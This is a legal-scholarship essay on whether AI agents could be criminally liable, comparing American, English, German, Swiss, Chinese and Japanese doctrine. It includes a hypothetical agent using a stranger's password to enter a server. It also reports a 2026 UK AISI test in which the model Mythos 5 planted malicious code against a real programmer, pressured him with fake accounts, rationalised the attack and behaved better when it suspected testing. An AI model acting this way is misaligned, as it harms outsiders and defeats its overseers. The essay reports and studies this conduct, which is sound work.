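Under the direct liability model, the AI itself commits the crime. Hallevy argues that once an AI has met every external and internal element of an offence, "there is no reason to prevent imposition of criminal liability upon it". The agent's entry into the supplier's server could then count as the prohibited conduct, and its record of how it got past the login page could count as the required knowledge. Hallevy sees no substantive legal difference between convicting companies and convicting AI, and thinks courts could adapt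 human penalties to machines. His paper *The Basic Models of Criminal Liability of AI Systems and Outer Circles* presents all three models as working within the current definitions of criminal law.

Opponents of the direct model reply that proving the elements of an offence is not enough for criminal liability, since courts may excuse a small child or a psychotic man even if they acted on purpose. An AI's records might prove what it registered and aimed at without showing that it could weigh reasons for obeying the law. Even if the definitions of intent and knowledge stayed the same, a legislature would have to make AI a legal person before it could be criminally liable.

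### Hu's conditions for robot criminals

The legal scholar Ying Hu would hold fewer machines criminally liable. Abbott and Sarch quote three conditions from Hu's article *Robot Criminals* (2019). The robot must have algorithms that can make nontrivial, morally relevant decisions, it must be able to communicate those decisions to humans, and people must have allowed it to act on its surroundings without immediate supervision.

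Hu calls a decision morally relevant if ordinary members of society might consider one option right and another wrong. A moral algorithm may follow strict rules, apply guiding principles or weigh the interests at stake. Hu compares such an algorithm to a company's internal decision structure. If a company acts intentionally when it acts through that structure, then a robot acts intentionally when it follows its moral algorithms, because it is acting for its own reasons. Hu does not think convicting the robot would absolve the people who made, trained or owned it.

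Hu described a type of robot that seemed likely to emerge, and current AI agents come close to it. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and the models can give a reason for refusing. But that reason may not match the process that produced the decision, so the condition about communication would have to require more than a fluent explanation.

Hu's condition about moral algorithms has an awkward result. Suppose one developer trains an agent to consider whether using a stranger's password is wrong, and another developer does not. If both agents break into the same server, only the first agent could be a criminal. Prosecutors would have to pursue the second agent's developer instead, which again requires proof of human fault.

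### How Abbott and Sarch make punishment possible

Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch, writing at the University of Surrey in England, defend punishing AI against most of the usual objections but then reject it. They begin with Random Darknet Shopper, an art project in which a program received $100 in bitcoin each week to spend at an online marketplace. A Swiss gallery exhibited the program's purchases, which included Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. The police seized the program and its purchases and later returned everything except the Ecstasy.

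In that case, the people who set up the program could have answered for what it did. Abbott and Sarch expect this to be true of almost all crimes involving AI. They focus on the exceptions, which they call Hard AI Crimes, where an AI does something that would be criminal for a human but no identifiable person has acted with criminal culpability.

Abbott and Sarch give the example of two expert programmers who each write part of the software for a self-driving car. The two parts interact in a way neither programmer could reasonably have foreseen, and the car deliberately drives at people in striped shirts. In other cases, many people may have made small mistakes that together caused serious harm, although no single mistake was bad enough to be a crime. Abbott and Sarch leave out the conscious strong AI that dominates the Chinese debate because they regard it as science fiction.

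Abbott and Sarch ask whether punishing the AI would bring benefits, whether it would break the limits that justice places on punishment, and whether some other response would work better. They concede that current AI would not respond to the threat of punishment. But if courts could order the destruction of a convicted AI, its developers, owners and users would risk losing the income from it, and might take more care to prevent serious harm. A conviction might also comfort victims. The legal scholar Christina Mulligan argues that people harmed by robots may need revenge on the robot. Abbott and Sarch are wary of this argument, because a popular demand for retaliation may still be unjust.

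The deterrent effect depends entirely on what the humans lose, so a financial charge on the owner could have much the same effect without putting the machine on trial.

Abbott and Sarch then turn to the objection that an AI is the wrong kind of thing to punish because it has no mental states and cannot weigh reasons. The first of their three answers is that a court could attribute a human's mental state to the AI, much as American courts attribute an employee's to a company under respondeat superior. This does not help with Hard AI Crimes, where there may be no guilty human mental state to attribute.

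A legislature could instead create strict liability offences that only an AI can commit. American criminal law would still require a voluntary act, usually a bodily movement guided by a conscious mind. Abbott and Sarch suggest that a statute could get round this requirement by giving AI systems a duty to avoid certain harms and punishing the failure to do so. They admit that convictions without fault might weaken the public condemnation that was supposed to be one of the benefits.

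Abbott and Sarch's most ambitious answer is to construct culpability and mens rea for the AI directly. On a leading theory, offenders are culpable if their conduct shows insufficient regard for interests the law protects. A company is culpable in this sense if it learns that its waste is seeping into a town's drinking water and carries on as before. They argue that the law could deem an AI culpable if it can take account of human interests and legal rules but acts in a way inconsistent with giving them proper weight.

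They base their test for intent on the philosopher Michael Bratman's observation that people who intend an outcome adjust what they do to bring it about. A court could ask whether a self-driving car was looking for ways to make a collision with a pedestrian more likely and adjusting its behavior accordingly. To decide whether an AI knew a fact, the court could ask whether it would confirm the fact if questioned, and whether it would revise its plans on learning that the fact was false.

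They test the account of intent on a car that hits pedestrians because fewer pedestrians mean fewer shadows on the road, which improves its scores on other measures of good driving. They suspect that the car would still hit them intentionally, just as an heir who kills a relative only for the inheritance kills intentionally.

By this standard, the agent in the price-list case probably intended to enter the server, since it changed its approach when it reached the login page. It is harder to say whether it knew that it lacked permission. It might answer correctly if asked afterwards, but that would not show that the lack of permission affected its decision. The standard gives courts something to investigate, although Abbott and Sarch accept that the expert evidence could be prohibitively expensive.

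Abbott and Sarch also reject the argument that investigators can always find a guilty human if they look hard enough. For that to be true, the state would have to criminalise brief lapses of attention and other tiny failures, and let the police search companies for them. Punishing an AI would also deprive innocent owners of a valuable system, but Abbott and Sarch point out that ordinary punishment hurts innocent people too, such as the children of prisoners. They conclude that no principle of justice rules out AI punishment altogether.

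### Why they still reject it

Abbott and Sarch think the costs of criminal liability for AI are too high. Legislatures would have to make AI a legal person, rewrite basic rules on acts and mental states, and find ways to enforce sentences against programs that are hard to switch off. Convictions might also encourage people to see machines as human and trust them too much.

They worry most about what they call rights creep, in which an AI person might begin with duties alone and gradually acquire rights. In 1933, Justice Louis Brandeis of the US Supreme Court warned that companies with too many rights could come to dominate the state. The court has since extended companies' rights to spend money on political speech and to claim religious exemptions. The history of companies shows that rights can grow, but companies have human owners and managers who fund their lawsuits. The firms that profit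 from AI systems would be the most likely to press for AI rights in the same way, which strengthens the concern.

Abbott and Sarch propose more modest changes. A new statute could punish malicious or reckless uses of AI and the failure to design, test and monitor it responsibly. Each AI would also have a "Responsible Person" with a legal duty to supervise it. For a commercial product, this would be the manufacturer or supplier. For other systems, it would be the owner, then the developer if there is no owner, and then the user if nobody can identify the developer. A company that held the role through one of its staff would have to choose an executive, so that it could not shift the blame to a junior employee.

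The Responsible Person would be guilty of a crime only if they negligently or recklessly failed to carry out these duties. Abbott and Sarch have serious reservations about convicting people who are not at fault, and would consider it only as a last resort. For compensation, they would extend civil liability or set up a fund like the American one for people injured by vaccines, which the government finances through a tax on vaccines.

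This would not fully close the responsibility gap. If the Responsible Person did everything the law required and the AI still caused serious harm, nobody would be guilty. The proposal makes such cases rarer by adding duties that someone can breach, and relies on compensation for the rest. Nezu's objection that naming a responsible person in advance burdens AI users is weaker here, because the default rule applies to ordinary users only when no manufacturer, owner or developer is available.

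In 2019, Abbott and Sarch also relied on the absence of high-profile Hard AI Crimes, and said the balance might change as AI did more. The unauthorised intrusions of 2026 weaken that part of their argument, but do not by themselves justify AI defendants, because the costs of making AI a legal person do not fall when intrusions become more common.

### Agents that hire people

In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) considers AI agents that commit crimes through people they hire online. The website RentAHuman already lets AI agents pay humans for physical jobs. In February 2026, an agent used it to look for someone to meet its user at the door of a Barcelona club with a cold Pepsi.

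In one of Krook's examples, an agent plans a terrorist attack and divides the preparations among strangers. One buys fertiliser, another a backpack, and others rent storage space or buy tickets to a sporting event. If none of them knows the plan, English law treats them as innocent agents and normally holds the person who used them liable. In *Saunders and Archer*, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she unknowingly passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder and not the wife. If an AI agent takes the husband's place and its user never wanted a crime, there may be nobody to convict.

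Krook works through five scenarios, including a misaligned agent, an agent with a criminal user and a team of agents. In one, a user asks an agent to "make me lots of money" and it sets up an illegal pyramid scheme. Krook considers the liability of the user, the agent, the developer and the hired worker in each scenario, which gives twenty outcomes. The party is clearly liable in one outcome, might be liable in ten depending on what they knew or intended, and is not liable in nine.

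These figures make the gap look larger than it is. In five of the nine cases where a party escapes liability, that party is the AI agent, which cannot be guilty under present law. A developer's innocence also leaves no gap if the user is guilty, as in the criminal-user scenario. The pyramid scheme illustrates the gap better, because the user, developer and workers might all have acted without criminal intent.

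Krook opposes prosecuting AI systems for practical reasons, including the problem of copies, which Kızılırmak and Nezu also raise. If a court punished one copy of an agent, the user could open a new chat and start again. Krook would instead extend the liability of the people involved. Deliberately bypassing an AI's safeguards could become an offence, though this might also criminalise researchers who do so to find weaknesses. Workers hired by an agent might have to make reasonable checks before accepting suspicious jobs.

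Under Krook's proposal, users would be strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. Krook compares them to keepers of dangerous animals, who can be liable without fault under Britain's Animals Act 1971. That Act deals with compensation, so the proposal would extend its approach to criminal law. Users' liability would also expand whenever news of AI misbehaviour spread. The employee who wanted a price list might be guilty because everyone had heard of agents breaking into servers, even if the employee had no practical way to change the agent's behaviour. Abbott and Sarch want to avoid this kind of conviction without fault.

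Krook's ideas for developers fit the problem better. Under an Australian approach called systems intentionality, courts can infer a company's state of mind from its systems, policies and practices, without finding one employee who knew everything. A company that released an agent after hardly any testing could therefore itself be reckless. Krook also wants strict liability for developers whose systems endanger society as a whole, as in the law on chemical pollution, but accepts that years of research have not eliminated jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round an AI's safeguards.

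### The machine's conduct as evidence against people

Anyone who wants to hold people liable has to prove what they did wrong, which can be difficult when an autonomous system is involved. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose using the system's own conduct and design as evidence, so that courts can examine the human choices that shaped it. They contrast this with making AI a legal person, which they compare to the creation of companies. A company is a separate person in law and can shield the people behind it.

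They would examine three features of the system:

| Feature of the AI | Evidence a court might examine | What it could help prove about a person |
|---|---|---|
| The goals it pursues | Training rewards, programmed objectives | Intent |
| Its ability to predict outcomes | Risk scores, logged warnings | Foresight of the harm |
| Its safety design | Safeguards, human oversight, known weaknesses | Lack of due care |

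In the price-list case, a court would ask whether the developer had rewarded the agent for finishing tasks regardless of access restrictions, whether the logs contained warnings about using other people's passwords, and whether the developer had built in any safeguards against using them. The answers might show that the developer was careless, or that a user had deliberately overridden good safeguards. Yu's compliance approach in China leads to similar questions about testing and design.

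Mukherjee and Chang warn that without such evidence, blame may fall on whichever human was closest. After the fatal Uber crash in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators found that the probable cause of the crash was the driver's failure to watch the road, which makes the case a less clear example of misplaced blame. But the driver's fault does not settle whether the company's choices also deserved prosecution.

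Most of Mukherjee and Chang's examples come from civil law, and their method has limits in a criminal trial. A logged warning may show what a developer should have known, which is useful in a negligence case. But to convict someone of an offence that requires knowledge, a prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the person actually knew. If courts treated every risk a system recorded as known to its developer, companies might also be tempted to record less. A legal duty to keep safety logs would reduce that temptation.

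They accept that, under their method, developers are not at fault if they could not reasonably have foreseen the harm and did not design the system badly. They see this as a safe harbour for careful firms. In criminal law, it would leave the hardest cases unpunished, much as Gleß and Weigend's limits on negligence do in Germany.

### Lawmakers and the fear of a liability shield

Critics of AI personhood share the worry, common in China, Germany and Japan, that people would use a machine's guilt to escape their own liability. They add that a convicted AI might own nothing except what its maker had given it, so a fine would cost the maker little. Several American states have explicitly barred AI from personhood, rather than just leaving it out of the definition of a person. Mukherjee and Chang note that Idaho's legislature provided in 2022 that AI "shall not be granted personhood", and that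 Utah adopted a similar ban in 2024. Utah's statute forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, animals, plants, land or bodies of water. An Ohio bill from 2025, House Bill 469, would ban AI personhood and make people responsible for the harm their AI systems cause.

These bans rule out Hallevy's direct liability model under state law unless the legislature repeals them. They also prevent the rights creep that worries Abbott and Sarch. But a ban only establishes that the machine is not liable, so the employee, the developer and the employer in the price-list case would be in the same legal position as before.

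A firm might also get around such a ban. The American scholar Shawn Bayern argues that existing statutes on limited liability companies could allow software to control a company without any human members. The company, not the AI, would then be the legal person, so a rule against AI personhood might not apply. To prevent such companies from being used to avoid liability, legislatures would have to require a human owner or manager who answers for them.

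The Law Commission of England and Wales, an independent body that recommends legal reforms, made no reform proposals in its 2025 discussion paper on AI and the law. The commission describes responsibility gaps and explains that autonomous systems can make it harder to prove causation and the mental state that an offence requires. It mentions giving some AI systems legal personality as a possible, though radical, way to fill those gaps. It thinks that present systems may not be advanced enough to justify this, but that lawyers should start discussing it now.

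Legal personality for an AI could consist only of obligations, as Abbott and Sarch observe, so it need not match the status of a human or a company. Utah's ban rules out even this limited form, but English lawmakers could still consider it.

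## Is culpability a fact about a mind or a status that society assigns?

Abbott and Sarch think a statute could deem an AI culpable, which assumes that a legislature can confer culpability. Most German scholars would reply that a statute can no more make a machine culpable than make it conscious. The two sides disagree about what a court does when it blames someone. On the traditional view, the court establishes a fact about the offender, that he could have obeyed the law and is to blame for not doing so. On the functional theory of culpability, the court assigns the offender a status to uphold the norm he broke.

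### What courts actually establish

Scholars who see culpability as a fact have proposed three conditions for it: consciousness, free will and an understanding of blame. Few require all three. Ye relies on consciousness and free will, while Gleß and Weigend rely on the ability to judge oneself and so understand blame. Courts once tried animals, but the modern rule is that they should convict only morally culpable humans. An essay in the European Review of Books calls this change "a victory of rationality" over the urge to blame whatever did the harm.

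In practice, German and Swiss courts rarely check these conditions, because they presume that adults are culpable. But Wohlers and Seelmann (2024), in *Schuldgrundsatz* ("The Culpability Principle"), point out that with young offenders the court must establish that they could see the wrong and act on that insight. If an AI ever stood trial, its case would be closer to the young offender's, because nobody has enough experience with machines to justify presuming that they are mature.

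Culpability is also a younger and vaguer concept than its constitutional rank in Germany suggests. According to the usual history, late nineteenth-century lawyers understood it as the offender's mental relation to the act, roughly intent or negligence. In 1907 the German jurist Reinhard Frank redefined it as blameworthiness, which is still the prevailing definition. But that definition leaves open what the offender is blamed for. Wohlers and Seelmann list several answers scholars have given, including the ability to act otherwise, openness to the appeal of a norm, the ability to weigh reasons sensibly, and responsibility for one's own character. The choice matters for machines because an AI agent may come close to weighing reasons sensibly, but it is hard to see how it could be responsible for a character that a developer's training gave it.

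In 1910 the jurist Kohlrausch called the ability to act otherwise a fiction the state needs. Wohlers and Seelmann think the problem remains, because one can believe in this ability but not establish it by rational inquiry. So Quarck's point that nobody can prove free will in humans either predates the debate about AI. The traditional side can reply that people assume others are free because they know from their own experience what it is like to deliberate, and other people are like them. A machine is much less like them, so the assumption has less support.

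### Culpability as a status

The best-known version of the functional theory comes from the German jurist Günther Jakobs, who described culpability as derived from general prevention. He used "general prevention" mainly to mean confirming to law-abiding citizens that the rules still hold, rather than frightening potential offenders.

People rely on others to stay out of their homes, for example. A burglar acts as though this rule did not count, and if nothing happened to him, his neighbours might begin to doubt it. By holding him culpable, the state declares that he was wrong and that the rule still holds. Nobody doubts the rule when a storm breaks down the same door. They don't doubt it when a man in a psychotic state breaks it down either, because they blame his illness. The court therefore assigns culpability where a breach would otherwise weaken the rule, and need not decide whether the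 burglar's brain could have produced a different decision.

In Switzerland, Simmler and Markwalder (2017), in *Roboter in der Verantwortung?* ("Robots Held Responsible?"), used robots to reopen the debate about this theory. They returned to the subject in English in *Guilty Robots?*, where they argue that if culpability is a status, biology does not determine who can hold it. An entity can hold it if society addresses its norms to that entity, expects it to comply and treats its breach as a challenge to the norm. Society does not treat machines this way now. If it came to do so, nothing in the concept of culpability would prevent a court from finding a machine culpable.

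The argument is not a recommendation to prosecute machines. Spilgies even lists a 2025 monograph by Simmler among the books that reject criminal liability for AI. One can consistently hold that the law could give machines this status but should not.

Researchers can study whether people are beginning to address norms to machines. According to the UZH Digital Society Initiative's *New Publication*, a notice from the University of Zurich, recent experiments suggest that people do blame AI systems and robots in some situations. The philosophers Markus Kneer and Michael Stuart explore one possible reason, that people are willing to ascribe guilty mental states to robots. This weakens Spilgies's claim that people do not see robots as able to defy a norm. But a participant who blames a robot in an experiment may only mean that it caused the harm, or may only be expressing frustration, as people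 do with ordinary machines. The functional theory requires people to hold the machine answerable even when they know that a company could correct it.

Wohlers adds a condition in his own chapter of *Schuldgrundsatz*. According to the summary by Schiemann (2025) in *Wolfgang Wohlers/Kurt Seelmann (Hrsg.): Schuldgrundsatz*, people must have good reasons to see the AI as a member of society and to respond to it with attitudes such as resentment. This makes facts about the machine relevant again, because a good reason for resenting something has to refer to what it is like. Wohlers thinks AI is unlikely to meet the present requirements for culpability.

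Wohlers and Seelmann think functional theories face this problem in general. If culpability is only a label for conduct the state needs to punish, the offender's abilities are irrelevant. If it depends on what people expect of one another, those abilities matter, because ordinary people assume that an offender could have acted differently. A functional theorist who takes the second view would have to explain why culpability depends on people's beliefs about machines but not on whether those beliefs are true.

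### A status that anything could receive

The main objection to the functional theory is that it would weaken the protection of human defendants. The culpability requirement protects people from punishment that might be useful to the state but is undeserved. If a court can assign culpability whenever the public needs reassurance, it could assign it to a mentally ill man whose crime has caused great anger. The German scholars Roxin and Greco, whom Wohlers and Seelmann quote, therefore defend culpability as an assumption that guarantees freedom against excessive punishment. On this view, culpability would no longer protect the accused if courts could assign it to anything.

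Wohlers and Seelmann reject this defence. They argue that blocking something undesirable does not by itself justify a requirement. If people turned out to be unable to act otherwise, the law could not keep assuming indefinitely that they can, however useful the assumption was.

Their argument shows that the barrier needs some other foundation, but not that the functional theory provides one. Jakobs and his followers can reply that society already has firm rules about who is culpable, and that these rules exempt small children and people with severe mental illness. The rules protect the accused as long as society keeps them, but the functional theory gives no reason to keep them if the public comes to want something else.

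Greco describes culpability as the reason offenders may not complain about their punishment, which helps explain why machines fit awkwardly into this dispute. A machine that cannot suffer has no complaint to answer, so requiring culpability would not protect it at trial. The danger is that courts might later apply a looser concept of culpability, developed for machines, to people. A legislature could reduce that danger by using a different word and a separate statute for machines, as Quarck suggests with his code for AI. It would then be harder to claim that a machine was guilty in the same sense as a person.

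Gless, who contributed another chapter to the volume, agrees with Simmler and Markwalder that only a functional concept of culpability could fit robots. But Schiemann reports that, for Gless, lawyers would also have to find an equivalent of human culpability that both justified and limited the prosecution of a machine.

Hörnle considers it unfair to reproach offenders on the ground that they could have decided otherwise, and she proposes to give up that reproach. A conviction would condemn only the unlawful act. Courts would first ask whether the defendant had the minimum ability to think and communicate that a criminal trial requires, which small children and some severely ill people lack. Schiemann doubts that an unlawful act alone can justify a punishment as serious as imprisonment. Schiemann's doubt matters less for a machine, which has no liberty to lose. Hörnle wrote about human defendants,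 but under her scheme the discussion of AI would no longer involve free will, only abilities that experts can test.

The choice between these theories matters more in practice in Switzerland than in Germany. Wohlers and Seelmann note that the Swiss constitution does not guarantee the culpability principle, and that Swiss courts must apply federal statutes even if they consider them unconstitutional. The Swiss parliament could therefore confer the status that Simmler and Markwalder describe, whereas the German parliament would first have to persuade the Constitutional Court that machines fall outside the principle.

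### Allies across borders

Scholars who disagree about whether AI could be a criminal may still agree about what culpability is. In China, Liu Xianquan and Ye both think that culpability depends on the offender's real capacities, and they disagree only about whether a machine could have them. The table groups scholars by what they think culpability depends on.

| Position | Scholars |
|---|---|
| Real capacities that no machine will have | Ye (China), Joerden (Germany) |
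| Real capacities that a machine might one day have | Liu Xianquan (China), Gaede, Gleß and Weigend (Germany), Kawaguchi (Japan), Hu (United States) |
| A status that society or the law could assign | Quarck in 2020 (Germany), Imai and Nezu (Japan), Abbott and Sarch (Britain and the United States), Simmler and Markwalder (Switzerland) |

Gaede is closer to Liu Xianquan than to Quarck's early article, since Gaede and Liu would both punish only a machine that really governed itself. Imai and Quarck both hold that the law ascribes free will, although Imai works within Japanese doctrine. Like Gaede and Liu, Hu looks for real capacities, but sets a lower standard. In *Robot Criminals*, Hu (2019) finds it much more plausible to treat some robots as moral agents on a less human-centred account of moral agency.

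Few scholars in the Chinese literature openly support the status view, but some use elements of it. Wu counts an AI's behaviour as an act if it is socially equivalent to a human act, which is a functional test of action but not of culpability. Liu Xianquan uses status arguments when he points out that the legislature made companies criminal subjects and suggests that one may presume free will in generative AI.

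People who agree about the nature of culpability can also disagree about whether to prosecute AI. Nezu, Abbott and Sarch all accept that the law could create the status, but only Nezu wants to use it.

### What present systems recognise and control

Those who look for real capacities make testable claims about what machines can do. Ye's claim that AI is competent only in single fields was out of date by December 2025. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, a British government research body, the best systems could by then complete software tasks that take a human expert more than an hour, and had outperformed experts with doctorates on some questions in chemistry and biology. This removes one argument against AI culpability but doesn't settle the matter, because a system can know many subjects well and still be indifferent to the law.

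The institute produced better evidence on that point in July 2026, when it was testing the hacking abilities of several models, including Mythos 5 from the American company Anthropic. Mythos 5 had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the institute had given the models access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

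UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the most serious run. Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in the software project of a real programmer who had no part in the exercise, and created fake accounts to pressure the programmer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm. The model had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise.

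That mistake, if honestly made by a human tester, would matter legally, because someone who believes that the target is part of the exercise does not intend to attack an outsider. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined whether the mistake explained the attack. On long tasks, a summary periodically replaces a model's record of its earlier work. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, corrected wording that misleadingly suggested a simulation, and added up to 16 clarifications indicating or stating that the programmer was a real person and that the model was on the real internet.

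They then let the model continue its task from each version of the summary for up to 50 turns, while a simulator without internet access made up the results of its commands. Separately, again using each version, they asked it direct questions about the programmer and the limits of the exercise.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, but it kept attacking just as often. With all 16 clarifications, it continued in all 25 runs, although the researchers also counted preparations for an attack. When they added a section to the summary with an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

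Mythos 5 could therefore apply a norm to the facts when someone asked it to. That comes close to what Liu Xianquan means by recognition capacity, since he requires only that a machine use the rules it contains to judge what its act means. Mythos 5 also had some control, because it held back in 22 of 25 runs once its notes contained an explicit prohibition. Yet the harm to a real person, which it could describe correctly, had no measurable effect on what it did. Mythos 5 met Liu Renwen's stricter test, that the actor be able to take a prohibition as a reason not to act, only in part, because an explicit prohibition usually stopped it but the general norm against harming outsiders did not.

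Supporters of AI liability could compare Mythos 5 to a thief who admits that theft is wrong but steals anyway, and who is an ordinary culpable offender. The comparison only works if the model could draw on its recognition of wrongdoing while it acted. The thief's knowledge and his theft belong to one person, who would usually have stopped if his reasons had been strong enough. When the researchers strengthened one reason step by step for Mythos 5, its conduct did not change. They suggest that its safety training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they had no access to the details of that training.

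The model's own explanations were also unreliable. When the researchers asked whether the programmer was real, 90 per cent of Mythos 5's answers cited a project file with instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. It sometimes cited the date, 2026, which was the actual year. All the invalid reasons the researchers found supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that it comes from training that rewards finishing tasks.

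Abbott and Sarch's test for machine knowledge looks at both a system's answers and whether it revises its plans. Mythos 5 often asserted that the programmer was simulated, but it did not revise its plan when the summary corrected this. By the second measure, the supposed mistake was not guiding the attack, so a court would have little reason to accept it as an excuse. Because the two measures can conflict, a court would have to decide which one counts as knowledge. In the price-list case, the agent might readily agree, if asked, that it should not use a stranger's password, but that answer would be weak evidence that the thought played any part when it typed the password in.

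### Differences between models

Mythos 5 was an extreme case. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, and Anthropic's Opus 5 in 1 per cent. The later Opus 5.5 never did. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because in 89 per cent of its runs it stated that the results of its commands were fabricated.

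The models gave different reasons for holding back. Opus 5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the exercise, while Mythos 5 mostly mentioned practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. Being stopped by an obstacle is not the same as following a norm. On this evidence, Opus 5 comes closer than Mythos 5 to the actor that Liu Renwen and Gaede have in mind, one that treats a norm as a reason.

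However, the newer Anthropic models also suspected more often that they were being tested, so the researchers cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from greater respect for the limits and how much from that suspicion. English-speaking lawyers have sometimes asked whether a defendant who claims he could not control himself would have done the same with a policeman at his elbow. If he would have stopped, he had control. By that standard, a model that behaves better when it suspects a test has control over its conduct, which supports a finding of criminal capacity even though the model is not trustworthy.

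Anthropic examined similar incidents of its own and found no single root cause in training for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. But it found that such reasoning had decreased in later models, and it thinks changes in training are responsible. The traditional side can use this finding, because if a developer can change how much a model respects outsiders by retraining it, the reproach "you should have cared more" seems to fit the developer better than the model.

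These experiments measure answers, recorded reasoning and conduct. A system could produce all of the results whether or not it was conscious, so the experiments cannot show whether it is. The evidence comes mostly from what the models said in simulated hacking exercises, so it may not describe how they behave in an office.

### What evidence each side would accept

Those who think culpability requires consciousness would need an accepted scientific theory of which systems are conscious, and evidence that a particular machine qualifies. Experiments on conduct would not be enough. Those who think culpability requires freedom from causal determination could accept no evidence from a program, but this requirement would also make it difficult to convict people.

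Scholars who require the ability to take in a reproach, including Gleß and Weigend, could learn from a stricter version of the UK AISI experiment. The model would have to attack less often as the evidence grew that attacking would harm an outsider, in step with its answers and without an explicit prohibition. The effect would have to hold when the model did not suspect a test and in situations unlike its training. After a reproach, the model would also have to change its conduct in related cases that nobody had mentioned. Failure across many models would support the present majority view in Germany. Success would leave these scholars with few observable differences between the machine and a human defendant, though it would not prove that the machine had a conscience.

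Functional theorists need evidence about how people react. Researchers could describe a harmful act by an AI to participants and compare their trust in the broken rule after a court condemned the machine, after the company repaired it, and after the company paid a fine. If repair or the fine restored trust as well as condemnation did, the functional theory would give no reason to call the machine culpable. If only condemnation restored trust, even among people who understood how the system worked, Simmler and Markwalder's condition would be nearly met. Those who value culpability as a protection for the accused would still want to know whether jurors who had convicted machines became more willing to convict people who could not help what they did.

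## Does corporate liability show that an AI could be liable?

Corporate liability seems to settle part of this dispute. Every country covered here except Germany convicts companies even though they have no minds, and supporters of AI liability ask why a machine should have to meet conditions that a company does not.

### The argument from companies

Courts already convict companies, which are not human, but as Nezu argues, this removes one objection to convicting a machine without showing that a machine is culpable. A better argument looks at why courts convict companies. Weigend gives the example of a large manufacturer whose defective cars kill people. Something must have gone wrong in design, testing or production, but the police may never find out who made the mistake, and the company has little reason to help them. Convicting the company avoids this problem, can bring victims redress,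 and gives the firm a strong reason to choose, train and supervise its staff properly. Lawyers accept the fiction of a guilty company because of these effects, and harm by AI can be just as hard to trace to one person.

In some ways, criminal liability looks easier to justify for AI than for companies. An AI agent takes in a situation, chooses a step and carries it out, whereas a company needs people to do all of that. In the price-list case, the agent's records would show when it entered the password, and few company decisions are recorded so clearly. In 1909 the US Supreme Court also rejected the view, which lawyers had once thought obvious, that a company could not commit a crime. Opponents of AI liability have to explain why their own certainty is better founded.

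The comparison depends on how a company comes to be guilty, and the rules differ from country to country.

### Whose fault makes a company guilty

American federal law has the widest rule. Under respondeat superior, a company is criminally liable for an offence that any employee, however junior, commits within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. In the 1909 case, in which a railway had paid illegal rebates on sugar shipments, the Supreme Court held that companies could be "charged with the knowledge and purposes of their agents", a passage Horder quotes in *Corporate criminal liability under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* (2025). In a 1987 case about unreported cash withdrawals, a federal appeal court even let a jury combine what several employees of a bank knew.

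English judges were more reluctant to punish anyone for another person's offence. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that an offence requiring fault was the company's own only if someone who was its "directing mind and will", in practice a director, had committed it. Horder sees this as a moral argument by proxy. Directors are moral agents, so by identifying the company with them, a court applies the same limits to convicting companies as to convicting people.

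The rule favoured large firms. According to the UK government's policy paper *Crime and Policing Bill* (2025), small companies often have one or two directors who oversee everything and whom prosecutors can charge, while large ones spread responsibility too widely. Parliament relaxed the rule for economic crimes in 2023 and for all offences in 2026. Under section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, in force since 29 June, a company is guilty if a senior manager commits an offence within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. A senior manager is someone with a significant role in running all or a substantial part of the business, or in deciding how to run it. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), warns that the offence need not benefit the company and that good prevention procedures are no defence. A company could therefore be guilty of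 a fraud that its own manager committed against it.

This rule is wide, but it defines a senior manager as "an individual", meaning a human being. If a board let an AI system run its whole purchasing department, the system's acts would not make the company guilty under section 250, although the same acts by a human head of purchasing could. The law firm CMS notes in *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) that a company can now be guilty of unauthorised computer access if a senior manager directs or authorises it. The employee in the price-list case did neither and was probably not a senior manager.

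Chinese law calls a company's offence a unit crime. Under Articles 30 and 31 of the Criminal Code, companies, institutions and other organisations are liable only for offences that the legislature has extended to them. The court normally fines the unit and also punishes the people directly responsible. The Supreme People's Court ruled in 1999 that if individuals misuse a unit's name to commit a crime and share the proceeds among themselves, only the individuals are guilty. Since 2015 a unit can be liable for illegally obtaining data from a computer system, so an employer whose management ordered a serious intrusion could itself be guilty.

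Japan's Penal Code contains no corporate offences, so prosecutors cannot, for example, charge a company with causing death by negligence. Many other statutes, including the competition and securities laws, contain dual-liability provisions, under which a court can punish both the company and an employee who commits an offence in the course of its business. The Supreme Court held in 1965 that the company's liability rests on a presumption that it failed to choose and supervise the employee with due care. The company may rebut this presumption.

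Germany fines companies without convicting them. Under section 30 of the Act on Regulatory Offences, a company may be fined if one of its leading managers commits an offence that breaches the company's duties or enriches it. The manager's offence can be a culpable failure to supervise staff, which is a regulatory offence under section 130. The Federal Constitutional Court gave the reasoning behind such rules in 1966, when it held that a company as such cannot act and that only the fault of the people who act responsibly for it can count.

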